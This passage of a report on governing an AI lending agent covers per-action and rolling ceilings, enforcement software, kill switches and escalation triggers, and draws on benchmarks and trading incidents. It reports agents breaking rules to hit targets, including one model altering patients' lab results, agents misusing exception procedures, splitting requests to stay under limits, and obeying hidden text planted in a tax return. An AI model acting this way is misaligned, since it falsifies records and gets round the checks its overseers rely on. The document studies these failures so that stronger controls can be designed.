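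Counting expected loss instead of the amount committed has some appeal because a well-secured loan puts less money at risk than an unsecured one. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a budget that charged each action for its likely unrecoverable loss let through 1.8 times as much business as one that charged the full amount. This advantage depended on accurate charges, and when the charges were half what they should have been, the agents exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs.

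A lending agent could easily get the charges wrong, because its estimate of the loss may come from the same faulty process as the approval. If it mistakes a borrower with a 25% chance of default for one with a 4% chance, the expected loss on a $30,000 loan falls from $4,500 to $720, and the loan uses less than a sixth of the room under the ceiling that it should. The bakery's lender should therefore count the amount committed rather than the expected loss. If it later offers secured loans, credit staff can set a fixed discount for each type of security and prevent the agent from changing it.

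If the bakery turns down its loan, the lender can add the $30,000 back to the amount the agent may still commit once the offer has expired. Repayments shouldn't increase that amount, because the ceiling limits how many decisions a fault could have affected, and a repayment doesn't undo the decision. If nobody knows whether a payment went through, Kurz and colleagues would keep counting it against the ceiling until the bank has reconciled its records.

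### Connected borrowers and split requests

The bakery's owner could get around a $50,000 ceiling by applying for $50,000 four times, or once through each of four companies. The agent might split the request itself if it learns that a $200,000 request fails and four smaller ones succeed. The lender can prevent this by comparing κ with everything the borrower and its connected businesses would owe, including undrawn credit and loans that staff approved. The total should cover all outstanding debt, because if it covered only the past five days, the agent could lend the bakery another $50,000 every week.

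*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* is stricter and requires escalation for any action that can pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses. An agent therefore can't avoid escalation by splitting a refund. But the example lender would also have to send the bakery's $30,000 loan to a person, which defeats the purpose of a ceiling. The rule suits an agent that pays out money only occasionally.

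A determined attacker can hide the connection between the parts of a split transfer, and then only a limit on the overall total helps. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass each agent's own limit, and the whole amount got through. A shared budget let through $459,000, however small the orders were, and capping each participant at 5% of that budget cut this to $200,000. The lender would still have lost money, but no more than a maximum it had set in advance.

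To decide which borrowers are connected, the lender can start from the rule that limits how much a US national bank or savings association may lend to one borrower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lending Limits* (1995) combines loans to separate borrowers in several situations, including these:

- One borrower passes the money to another, other than in a genuine purchase at arm's length.
- Both borrowers depend on the same source of repayment, and neither has other income that could repay its debts in full.
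- The same person controls both, and at least half of one's annual receipts or spending comes from dealings with the other.

Suppose the bakery's owner also owns a flour wholesaler that makes 60% of its sales to the bakery. The rule would combine their loans. If the figure were 20%, common ownership alone wouldn't be enough to combine them. The lender may want its agent to use a broader test, such as a shared owner, guarantor or bank account, which software can check without studying either firm's sales. Officers would spend some time reviewing false matches, but the broader test would make it harder to get a $200,000 request approved as several smaller requests.

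### Statutory limits on one borrower

The legal limit on lending to one borrower is 15% of a bank's capital and surplus, which is broadly its regulatory capital plus its reserves for loan losses. The bank can lend another 10% if readily marketable collateral fully secures the extra amount. Loans to a corporate group have a separate cap of 50%. Banks in good condition can also seek approval to lend more to small businesses where state law allows state-chartered banks to do so, but the total for one borrower can't exceed 25%. Contractual commitments to lend count towards the limits.

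For a bank with $100 million of capital and surplus, the basic limit is $15 million, which is 300 times the agent's per-action ceiling and more than its rolling ceiling. The law protects a bank from the failure of one large borrower, so it does little to limit the losses from an agent that makes 397 bad loans of $30,000 each.

A loan within the agent's ceilings may still be illegal. If a customer already owes the bank $14.99 million through other departments, an unsecured $30,000 loan takes the customer's total debt over the legal limit. The bank has to check that total separately, and escalating the case doesn't allow an officer to approve the loan. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires loans below the limit to be consistent with safe and sound banking. The federal rule doesn't cover the bakery's lender if it isn't a national bank or savings association, though other lending laws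 may.

### Sectors and agents that share a model

Unconnected borrowers can still fail for the same reason. If the agent consistently underestimates restaurants' rent, it could use up its whole ceiling on restaurants that can't repay. The lender could cap each sector at 20% of the rolling ceiling, or about $2.4 million. A fault that affected only restaurants and had the same 12.6% excess loss rate would then cost about $300,000. Once the agent reaches a sector's cap, a person should decide further applications from that sector, so that creditworthy restaurants can still get loans.

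The lender can look at how its agent processes applications and set limits for the groups of loans most likely to share an error. This may be more useful than dividing the loans by industry. For example, an agent might make the same error on all applicants who submit statements from one bank, or on all who come through one broker.

Several agents can share an error too. Suppose the lender uses one agent for new loans, another for credit lines and a third for renewals, all built on the same language model. If each has its own $11.9 million ceiling and an update damages all three, the expected extra loss is $4.5 million. The agents don't have to communicate for this to happen. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use the term "shared-environment coupling" for agents that react to the same signals without coordinating. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend monitoring the total across agents that share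 a model supplier or a system for carrying out actions.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation suggests that the problem grows quickly with the number of agents. Individual limits were enough for ten purchasing agents, but the company's exposure reached 9.7 times its tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The simulation assumes that one event can prompt all the agents to act, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked for this in recorded runs of real language-model agents. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action.

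The lender's three agents should therefore share one $11.9 million ceiling. However, one faulty or busy agent can use up the whole amount. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, limiting a rogue workflow to 60% of the budget raised the share of work that a normal workflow completed from 48% to 89%.

An agent can also exceed its ceiling through delegation, if it has nearly reached the limit and hands work to a new agent that starts from zero. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the new agent inherits the amount already used. A shorter list of permitted actions wouldn't be enough, because the new agent could repeat those actions until it had spent a second full budget. The software must also check and record each approval in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last $30,000.

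### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The $11.9 million ceiling is less exact than it looks. It would be $8.1 million if the fault raised the default rate to 35% instead of 25%, and the lender has no data on faults that haven't happened yet. The board chose the $1.5 million, and a different board might choose $500,000.

Legal limits also involve choices. According to the Federal Register (1995), limits on a national bank's lending to one borrower date from the Currency Act of 1863, and Congress raised the figure from 10% to 15% of capital and surplus in 1982. The derivation at least lets people argue about specific assumptions. An officer who thinks five days is optimistic, for example, can work out the effect of changing it. The lender should round the result down, write the assumptions beside it and revise them when its tests or losses suggest better ones.

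### The cost in slower loans

The objection that ceilings slow down good loans is stronger. If the lender approves 600 loans a week, a ceiling of 397 average loans leaves 203 for people, or about ten officers' work at 20 files each. The $1.7 million fraud ceiling would leave 543 loans, enough for about 27 officers. These are upper estimates because the agent will have prepared the files, but the lender would still have to pay for the officers' time. The applicants who wait also aren't necessarily the risky ones, since the bakery might wait only because it applied on a Thursday, after the agent had reached its ceiling for the week.

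Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that budgets blocked much less routine business. A budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the ordinary orders that came before the burst, and half that budget still let through 93%. Those figures are too optimistic for the bakery's lender, because its normal $18 million of weekly lending is about 150% of its ceiling, while routine orders in the simulation used about 85% of the budget. Ordinary orders in the simulation also stalled once the burst had used up the budget. Letting a person approve up to 50 more in each period restored 93% of that business but added $75,000 in exposure.

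Those extra approvals came out of a separate, recorded allowance and didn't raise the agents' own budget. The lender can do the same. A loan that an officer decides shouldn't use up the agent's rolling ceiling, but it should still count towards the borrower's total. Aldridge and Krawciw's rule for breaches also needs adapting, because halting the agent every time it reached K would stop it almost every week. The lender could send only the excess to people in a normal week, and halt the agent fully only when demand can't explain the total.

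The best remedy is to find faults faster. If the lender could find and stop a fault within three days, it could lend $11.9 million in any three-day period, or about $19.8 million over five days. That would cover a normal week's lending without raising the tolerated loss. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the value of financial agents comes from enlarging the set of actions that people can safely delegate. Unlike simply raising the ceiling, better detection enlarges that set.

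### Requests just below the line

Any fixed limit gives people a reason to keep their requests within it. Once brokers learn that a request for $50,000 gets an answer in minutes and one for $51,000 takes days, they will advise their clients to ask for $50,000. Some businesses will then borrow less than they need, and may run out of money halfway through a project.

The agent can cause the same problem by reducing a request to fit its limit. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with a $1,200 refund request and an agent whose limit was $500. An unrequested $500 refund counted as a failure, because the customer hadn't agreed to accept less. In one arrangement with no enforced ceiling, the agent handled the request properly in 5% of 60 trials, while a team of specialised agents did so in 95%. The lender should require its agent to pass on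 the amount the borrower asked for and leave any smaller offer to a person.

Clustering is less serious for the lender than for these borrowers, since a $50,000 loan still puts only $50,000 at risk. It becomes a problem if the loans near the ceiling are worse than the rest, or if they are parts of a larger request. Checking the borrower's total should catch split requests. To find out whether the loans are worse, staff can reassess more of those between $45,000 and $50,000 and compare the number of such requests before and after the ceiling took effect. The lender can also send a random share of smaller applications to officers, so that asking for less never guarantees a decision without human review. Keeping the ceiling secret would probably not work for long, because brokers could infer it from how quickly answers arrive.

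## Making the limits hold in software

The bakery's lender now has a ceiling of $50,000 on each approval and $11.9 million on approvals in any five working days. To make these limits binding, the lender needs separate software, known as an enforcement point, that checks each approval and refuses any that breaks a limit, whatever the agent has concluded. Adding a line to the agent's instructions, such as "never approve more than $50,000 without an officer", would be quickest, but the agent's language model processes that line alongside the application, the lender's policies and everything else in the case, and may still approve $60,000.

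Instructions couldn't enforce the rolling ceiling even if the agent followed them perfectly. The copy of the agent that handles the bakery's application has access only to that application, so it can't check how much the other copies have lent this week.

### How often agents break the rules

An agent is most likely to break a rule when the rule keeps it from reaching its target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios of this kind, with ethical, legal or safety limits written into the agent's instructions. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model changed the other 25 patients' lab results to make them qualify, on the grounds that the originals were probably data entry errors.

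In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four language models grading the runs agreed on whether the agent had intentionally broken a rule. The share of runs with such a violation ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and was 25% or more for nine of the 12 models. Softer wording didn't reliably reduce violations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 17.5% of runs when the prompt demanded that it meet the target and in 25% when the prompt only described why the target mattered. A lending agent with a weekly quota of approvals would be under similar pressure.

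Where a rule appears also makes a large difference to whether agents follow it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models everyday tasks in simulated organisations, including a payments company. The agents could finish each task only by breaking a rule. They broke it in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when the same rule appeared only in an internal document, such as a finance procedure that requires two signatures before a payment. The rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to keep going until the work was done and sent them back whenever they stopped early.

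In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure to finish, the agent had seen the relevant passage before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. A clearer policy manual would therefore have prevented few of these violations.

A lender can't treat these percentages as its own agent's error rate. In every scenario the task conflicted with the rule, and the agents couldn't ask anyone for an exception, whereas the bakery's lender lets its agent escalate. Results also varied widely around the averages. On document rules under pressure, individual models ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The results support stating a limit directly in the agent's instructions, but even at 8.5%, an agent that received 40 requests a week above its ceiling would wrongly approve three or four of them.

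The τ-bench tests are closer to routine customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in the second version, τ²-bench, some tasks require the agent to make a change correctly and others require it to refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench's airline and retail sections, with every change to the database recorded. Without added safeguards, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the retailer, a good reason not to apply a figure from one line of business to another.

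A banking test in the same family measures whether the agent completes the job, not whether it stays within limits. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks for a fictional financial company whose products and procedures fill 698 documents. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no model completed more than 13.4% in all four attempts. Even with the relevant documents supplied, the best score was 39.7%. Models have improved quickly since then, and the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3% in December 2026. A failed task may be harmless if the agent merely left something undone, but a lender shouldn't rely on an agent that fails about half of such tasks to apply its own limits.

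A ceiling in separate software stays the same when the model changes. A lender that relied instead on choosing an obedient model would have to repeat the choice at every update. When Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, violations had risen in four product families and fallen in five. Good test results also leave room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, so the result is statistically compatible with failures in up to 8.8% of scenarios.

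### An enforcement point step by step

The lender gives the login that can approve loans to the enforcement point and withholds it from the agent, which can only submit proposals. The bakery's $30,000 loan would then go through six steps:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format that names the borrower, the amount, the terms and the account to be paid. Software can't compare a paragraph of free text with a ceiling.
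2. The enforcement point confirms which agent sent the proposal and looks up the action in the register. It adds the $30,000 to everything the bakery and its connected businesses could already owe, and compares the sum with the $50,000 ceiling.
3. It reserves $30,000 of the allowance remaining under the rolling ceiling, so that no other approval can use it.
4. It decides whether to permit, escalate or refuse the action. If it escalates or refuses, it releases the $30,000.
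5. It checks that nothing relevant has changed and instructs the loan ledger to create the loan. The instruction carries a unique number, so the ledger won't create a second loan if a dropped connection makes the enforcement point send it again.
6. It logs the proposal, the figures and limits it used, the decision and the result. It logs refusals too, because a run of them may be the first sign of a fault.

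The figures in the second step should come from the lender's records, not from the agent's memo. Im's experiment shows why. Im added safeguards that checked the evidence before a change, returned a rejected change to the agent for correction, or stopped and handed the conversation to a human, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because they relied on a summary that left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

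The reservation in the third step doesn't authorize the loan. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system that sets aside funds for an order and later treats that record as authority to send the order, even though nothing has checked the current price or the risk limits. The paper's design issues a different kind of receipt for each purpose, ties it to one exact action and checks it again before use. Suppose the bakery's loan waits overnight and an officer lends $40,000 to the owner's flour wholesaler before it goes out. The $30,000 reservation is still valid, but the approval isn't, because the connected total is now $70,000.

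Tang and colleagues' prototype matched its specification on all 616 cases they wrote for it. They note that this shows conformity with the specification and isn't an independent measure of safety. A version of their response check has also handled real customer requests at a digital-asset platform. An internal review was favourable, but they could not publish figures on the check's effect.

For the fourth step, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes enforcement software that can permit, escalate or refuse a proposed action, narrow the agent's permissions, or rewrite the action before it takes effect. Rewriting makes sense for replacing a raw account number with a coded reference, but changing a loan amount this way would be a mistake, just as it would be for the agent to cut a request to fit its limit.

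The same architecture requires the system to fail closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every check succeeds. If the bakery's lender loses its enforcement point for an afternoon, the agent can't approve anything, and officers handle the applications. The checks themselves add little delay. In a reference implementation, each policy decision took a few millionths of a second, although a lender would need longer to query its ledger.

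Im's results are discouraging for any lender that wants to use a second language model as the enforcement point because it can read policies written in ordinary prose. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and a language model that read the transcripts missed at least 10. A stronger model missed six. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also flagged most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

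A simple rule that compared whether the task required a change with whether one had occurred also caught all 11. The rule relied on the benchmark's answer to whether a change was required, which no lender has for a live application. But checking a money ceiling takes only arithmetic, because a $60,000 approval exceeds $50,000 whether or not the bakery deserves the loan. The lender can keep language models for questions that arithmetic can't settle.

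### When two approvals arrive together

The reservation prevents an error that is easy to miss in testing. Suppose the agent has committed $11.85 million in the past five working days, which leaves $50,000 under the ceiling. Two copies of the agent then each propose a $30,000 loan at almost the same moment, one for the bakery and one for a florist.

| Event | Check first, record later | Check and reserve in one step |
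|---|---|---|
| Bakery's proposal arrives | The total reads $11.85 million and would become $11.88 million, so the loan passes | The loan passes and the total becomes $11.88 million at once |
| Florist's proposal arrives | The total still reads $11.85 million, so the loan passes | The total would become $11.91 million, so the case goes to a person |
| Final total | $11.91 million | $11.88 million |

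In the middle column, the enforcement point checks the florist's loan after approving the bakery's loan but before recording it. Each loan fits under the ceiling by itself, but together they exceed it by $10,000.

An overrun of $10,000 hardly matters, but the overrun grows with the number of simultaneous proposals. If 100 copies of the agent were clearing a backlog and all read the same total of $11.85 million, the actual total could reach $14.85 million, about 25% above the ceiling. An out-of-date total causes the same problem even when proposals arrive one by one. At 600 approvals in a 40-hour week, a total that refreshes hourly would miss about 15 loans, or $450,000, and a faulty agent could approve far more than that in an hour.

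The database can prevent this by checking the total and adding the new amount in one indivisible operation, so that the second proposal has to wait for the first. The wait could slow down a business that makes thousands of decisions a second, but a lender that makes 1,000 a week wouldn't notice it.

If the enforcement point crashes between the third and fifth steps, the $30,000 stays reserved for a loan that may never exist. As with a payment whose outcome is unknown, the software should release the money only after checking the ledger to confirm that no loan went through.

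### Tying approval to an action's effect

Suppose the enforcement point sends any use of the "approve loan" operation above $50,000 to an officer. The agent might still give the bakery access to $60,000 by raising its credit limit, renewing an old loan for a larger amount or posting a correction that credits its account. The five-plane architecture paper lists this threat as approval evasion. It can happen because the rule names one operation, while the lender is worried about the result.

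Even without an attacker, an agent under pressure to finish may try another route when the first one fails. In a judged sample of 178 violations, Lee and colleagues found that agents most often broke the rules by using an exception procedure, such as an emergency option, after the normal route was blocked. The agents had often read the conditions for using that procedure and could see that the case didn't meet them.

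The architecture ties the approval requirement to a capability, the power to cause a particular effect. The bakery's lender could define one effect as "increases what a borrower can owe" and mark every operation in its action register that has this effect. All the marked operations would count towards the same ceilings, and an officer would have to approve any that exceeded them. The enforcement point refuses any action missing from the register, so a supplier's new operation is blocked until staff have classified it.

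This now depends on people marking operations correctly, and they can make mistakes. As a second check, the software could compare the borrower's maximum debt before and after each proposed transaction, whichever operation the agent uses. An unmarked operation that raised the bakery's debt by $60,000 would then still trigger the rule. The paper supports its approach mostly with reasoning. Its reference implementation tests the decision software, but the paper leaves trials with live agents for later work.

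### Limits in automated trading

This problem arose in securities markets long before it arose in lending, because trading software was already committing firms' money without a person approving each order. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, that have a mistaken price or size, or that look like duplicates. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

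Since 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order before it reaches the market. They must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Another required control disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

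The limit on order size and the firm-wide threshold resemble the lender's per-action and rolling ceilings, respectively. Two large losses show how a firm can have limits on paper, or even in software, and still fail to stop a mistake.

### Knight Capital in 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, traces the loss to an update that a technician copied to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched that function on.

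That old function had once stopped sending orders when a customer's request was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that kept count and hadn't retested the function, so the eighth server kept buying and selling. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions.

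Knight had several controls, but they were in the wrong place or couldn't stop an order. Its checks for mistaken orders came before the faulty system, and nothing compared the orders leaving that system with the orders that had entered it. The unexplained positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any automatic block. The main monitoring tool relied on a person to spot trouble, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't act on them.

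Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run the old function too. Knight had no procedure for when its technologists should disconnect. Each minute of delay cost the firm about $10 million on average.

Knight could have found the weakness after an incident in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

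### Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, found controls that worked and controls that didn't. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives these amounts:

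| Stage | What happened | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Arrival in the trading system | Controls blocked seven orders | $189 billion |
| Execution | Four controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $26 billion, including shares already sold |
| Cancellation, 14 minutes after entry | The trader cancelled everything still unsold | $1.4 billion sold |

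Only about 0.3% of the mistaken order was sold, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large UK financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

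The most important missing control was a hard limit on the value of the whole basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had since 2013. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock in an order, but the 349 lines of the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so many of them passed. That limit would have allowed a 349-line basket worth up to $698 billion. A lender with a per-action ceiling but no rolling ceiling has the same gap.

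A limit can also become ineffective after the firm sets it. When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup had raised the level of a key control that suspended live orders, and it had not reviewed whether the new level was still effective. If the bakery's lender raises a ceiling for a busy season, the software should restore the old ceiling on a set date.

Human monitoring didn't make up for these gaps. The team that usually watched such orders had handed the work to another desk because of staff leave, and that desk didn't escalate the alerts. A separate risk team's system filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts, and that team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

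### Hard blocks and warnings

The FCA defines a hard block as a trading limit that an individual trader can't override. A soft warning lets the trader continue. Citigroup's system displayed 711 messages of both kinds in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings without scrolling down. A second window then displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

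For an AI agent, a warning is just more text for its model to process, so it has the same weakness as a written instruction. In one respect, a warning may work even less well on an agent than on a person, because Citigroup's trader hadn't noticed the mistake, while most of the agents in Lee and colleagues' sample had written the rule down before they broke it. The bakery's lender should use hard blocks for every limit on its agent and keep warnings for staff.

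Hard blocks will sometimes stop a good loan, so the lender needs a way to release it. Neither the agent nor anyone with an interest in the sale should be able to do this. The EU trading rules allow a firm to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, once the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A lender can use a lighter process for routine cases, in which an officer approves the loan under their own login and limit.

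### Kill switches for a lending agent

A kill switch is an external control that stops an agent immediately. The lender can use the enforcement point as a simple kill switch by setting the rolling ceiling to zero, which prevents the agent from approving anything while officers carry on lending. The lender should also cancel the agent's logins, in case it has an unknown route to the ledger.

Staff need to know in advance who can use the switch and when. Knight's experience suggests that someone on duty should be able to stop the agent without first holding a meeting or diagnosing the problem, and that repairs should begin only after it has stopped. Some stops can be automatic, like the EU's limit on repeated runs of a trading strategy. The example lender approves about 120 loans on a normal day, so it might suspend the agent once it reaches 200 approvals in a day and have a credit officer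 decide whether to restart it.

Deciding what to do with unfinished work is harder. If the switch cuts everything off, the bakery could be left with an approved loan but no money, when it may have promised to pay for its oven on Friday. Staff should hold payouts that haven't left, check them quickly and honour any loan the lender is already bound to make. Other functions, such as recording repayments, should keep running, or borrowers who had paid on time would appear to be late.

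A kill switch can't recover money the agent has already lent. At the rolling ceiling, the agent can lend an average of about $2.4 million a day. The fault in the earlier calculation has an excess loss rate of 12.6%, so each day before someone uses the switch adds about $300,000 to the expected loss.

### What carries over to lending

The market access rule doesn't apply to a lender's loan approvals, but much of the engineering does. Knight's checks came too early, so a lender should put its enforcement point at the last step before it becomes committed. It should also compare the payouts leaving the payments system with the approvals that went in, which would catch a system that paid the bakery twice even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Citigroup had no limit on the basket as a whole, which supports setting a hard ceiling on the total. The rule's annual review and certification are also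 worth copying, because they make a senior person answer for whether the controls work.

The largest difference is that mistakes show sooner in trading than in lending. Knight's staff could see the unwanted positions as soon as the market opened, though they couldn't tell where the positions came from, whereas a bad loan can stay hidden for months. A trading firm can also usually take just hours or days to sell shares it bought by mistake and find out what the mistake cost, while the bakery's lender may wait years for its money.

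Blocking an action can also do more harm in lending than in trading, because a lender that blocks a sound loan leaves a business without money it needs, while a trading firm that blocks one of its own mistaken orders seldom hurts anyone.

Errors are also easier for software to detect in trading than in lending. An order for $444 billion is obviously wrong, and software can compare a share order with the market price or with an identical order sent a second earlier. A loan has no market price to check against, and a bad loan may be an ordinary size. If the bakery's tax return contradicts its bank statements, a $30,000 approval still passes every ceiling.

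## Choosing the signals that send a case to a person

The lender needs escalation triggers that respond to the evidence as well as the amount, so that they catch a $30,000 loan that rests on contradictory documents. Every trigger takes up officers' time and makes some creditworthy borrowers wait, so a trigger is worth having only if mistakes are much more common in the cases it picks out than in the rest. The lender has to check this before relying on the trigger.

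### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example at the bakery's lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The bakery asks for $60,000, above the $50,000 ceiling | Misses a bad loan of ordinary size |
| Missing data | One of three required bank statements hasn't arrived | A forged statement fills the gap |
| Unfamiliar case | The applicant runs a floating restaurant, and the lender has never financed one | Misses mistakes about common businesses |
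| Low model confidence | The agent's language model gives "approve" only a slightly higher probability than "refuse" | Models can be confident and wrong |
| Conflict | Bank deposits are 40% below declared revenue | Two sources can share an error |
| Customer request | The bakery's owner asks for an officer or disputes a figure | Many borrowers don't know they can ask |
| Suspected manipulation | An uploaded tax return contains hidden text telling the agent to approve the loan | New tricks get past checks designed for old ones |

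Software can check for a large amount, a missing document or a customer's request for a person without making a judgement about credit. If a customer asks for a person, the agent shouldn't weigh up whether they need one. To identify unfamiliar cases, the lender can count its past loans to similar businesses and escalate when there are fewer than, say, 30.

Missing data needs a firm rule because a language model may produce an answer anyway. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) criticises insurance workflows in which a single model decides from the application text, because they have no structured way to handle missing context. In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) describe how their own insurance prototype looked up a courier firm's federal safety rating, found none, and rated the firm's operations a medium risk with reduced confidence.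 If the bakery's lender treated a missing bank statement as average, an applicant with a terrible month would do better by leaving that statement out. The lender should escalate the case if the agent has asked for a required document and hasn't received it.

Singh and Bhowmick's prototype separates hard stops, which always go to a person, from warnings, which only lower a confidence score. Fixed code applies the hard stops, and a language model judges the warnings. Across 20 synthetic scenarios, the prototype enforced every hard stop correctly but reached the right decision in only 70% of the scenarios, and the mistakes were mostly in rules that need judgement. The test is small, but it supports using fixed code for any trigger that staff can write as a fixed rule. The code still depends on correct figures, and in this prototype a language model extracted the figures from the documents.

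Triggers that rely on a model's judgement of what looks suspicious can also discriminate. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications. They inserted deposits from various payers and asked the models which could be of foreign origin. The models picked 15.7% of the deposits from payers with English names and 74.0% of those from payers with non-English names. A trigger built on that judgement could delay the bakery's loan because of its customers' names.

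Each additional trigger also adds false alarms. If each of the seven triggers fired independently on 3% of sound applications, 19% of them would go to a person. At 600 sound applications a week, that is about 115 cases.

### Five kinds of conflict

A conflict can reveal a mistake even when each document looks fine by itself and the agent is confident.

The simplest kind of disagreement is between two sources. For example, a bakery declares annual revenue of $600,000, but its bank statements show deposits at a rate of $360,000 a year. The owner may have exaggerated, or the bakery may have a second account or pay suppliers in cash before banking the rest of its takings. The agent can't tell which by rereading the same documents.

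Language models are also unreliable at noticing such mismatches. In MortarBench, models compared synthetic bank statements with the applicant's stated finances, and the best scored 80.8% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included items. Toles and colleagues traced the causes of 36 of that model's errors on questions about lists of transactions and found that ten came from failing to match values properly. For instance, the model assumed that rent payments were valid even though they exceeded the total stated in the application. Once the figures are in a database, ordinary software should do the comparison.

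Two models can also disagree. Suppose the lender's main credit model gives the bakery a 3% probability of default, while an older model that it keeps as a check gives 12%. One may use information that the other lacks, or may have been trained on borrowers unlike the bakery.

The agent's reasoning can also conflict with the credit model's score. The agent's memo might describe falling deposits and two bounced rent payments while the model returns a 3% probability of default, because the model doesn't use those facts. The lender should have the agent commit to its own risk grade before it receives the score, because otherwise the agent may fit the grade to the score.

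An instruction may contradict policy, as when a sales manager tells the agent to skip the third bank statement for a valued broker's client but the lender requires three. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that extracts rules from a lending policy and checks applications against them. It detected most of the known policy exceptions, and experts confirmed its findings were valid. It also raised some false alarms and tended to interpret the policy conservatively. The test covered only one policy framework and a limited number of applications.

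The final signal is disagreement between agents. For example, an identity agent might confirm the bakery owner's identity while a fraud agent finds that the application came from a device involved in an earlier fraud. Some designs create disagreement on purpose. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model breaks down an answer and defends it, while a second looks for weaknesses and accepts, challenges or rejects it. The bakery's lender could escalate any approval that the second model doesn't accept.

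### Turning disagreement into a number

A trigger needs a number that software can compare with a limit. For two amounts of money, the lender can divide the difference by the larger amount:

Conflict = (larger − smaller) ÷ larger

For the bakery's revenue, this gives ($600,000 − $360,000) ÷ $600,000 = 40%.

The lender can use the expected-loss formula to convert the gap between two models' probabilities of default into money. If one model estimates 3% and the other 12%, the gap is nine percentage points. At a 60% loss given default, their expected losses on a $30,000 loan differ by 9% × 60% × $30,000 = $1,620. On a $5,000 loan, the same gap comes to only $270, and the lender might decide not to send the case to a person.

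Software can assess the agent's reasoning by counting the steps between the agent's risk grade and the grade that the score implies. A conflict between an instruction and the policy doesn't need a scale, since the instruction either breaks a rule or doesn't. When several agents disagree, the fraud agent's objection should be enough to escalate the case even if the other agents have no concerns, so a majority vote would be a poor measure.

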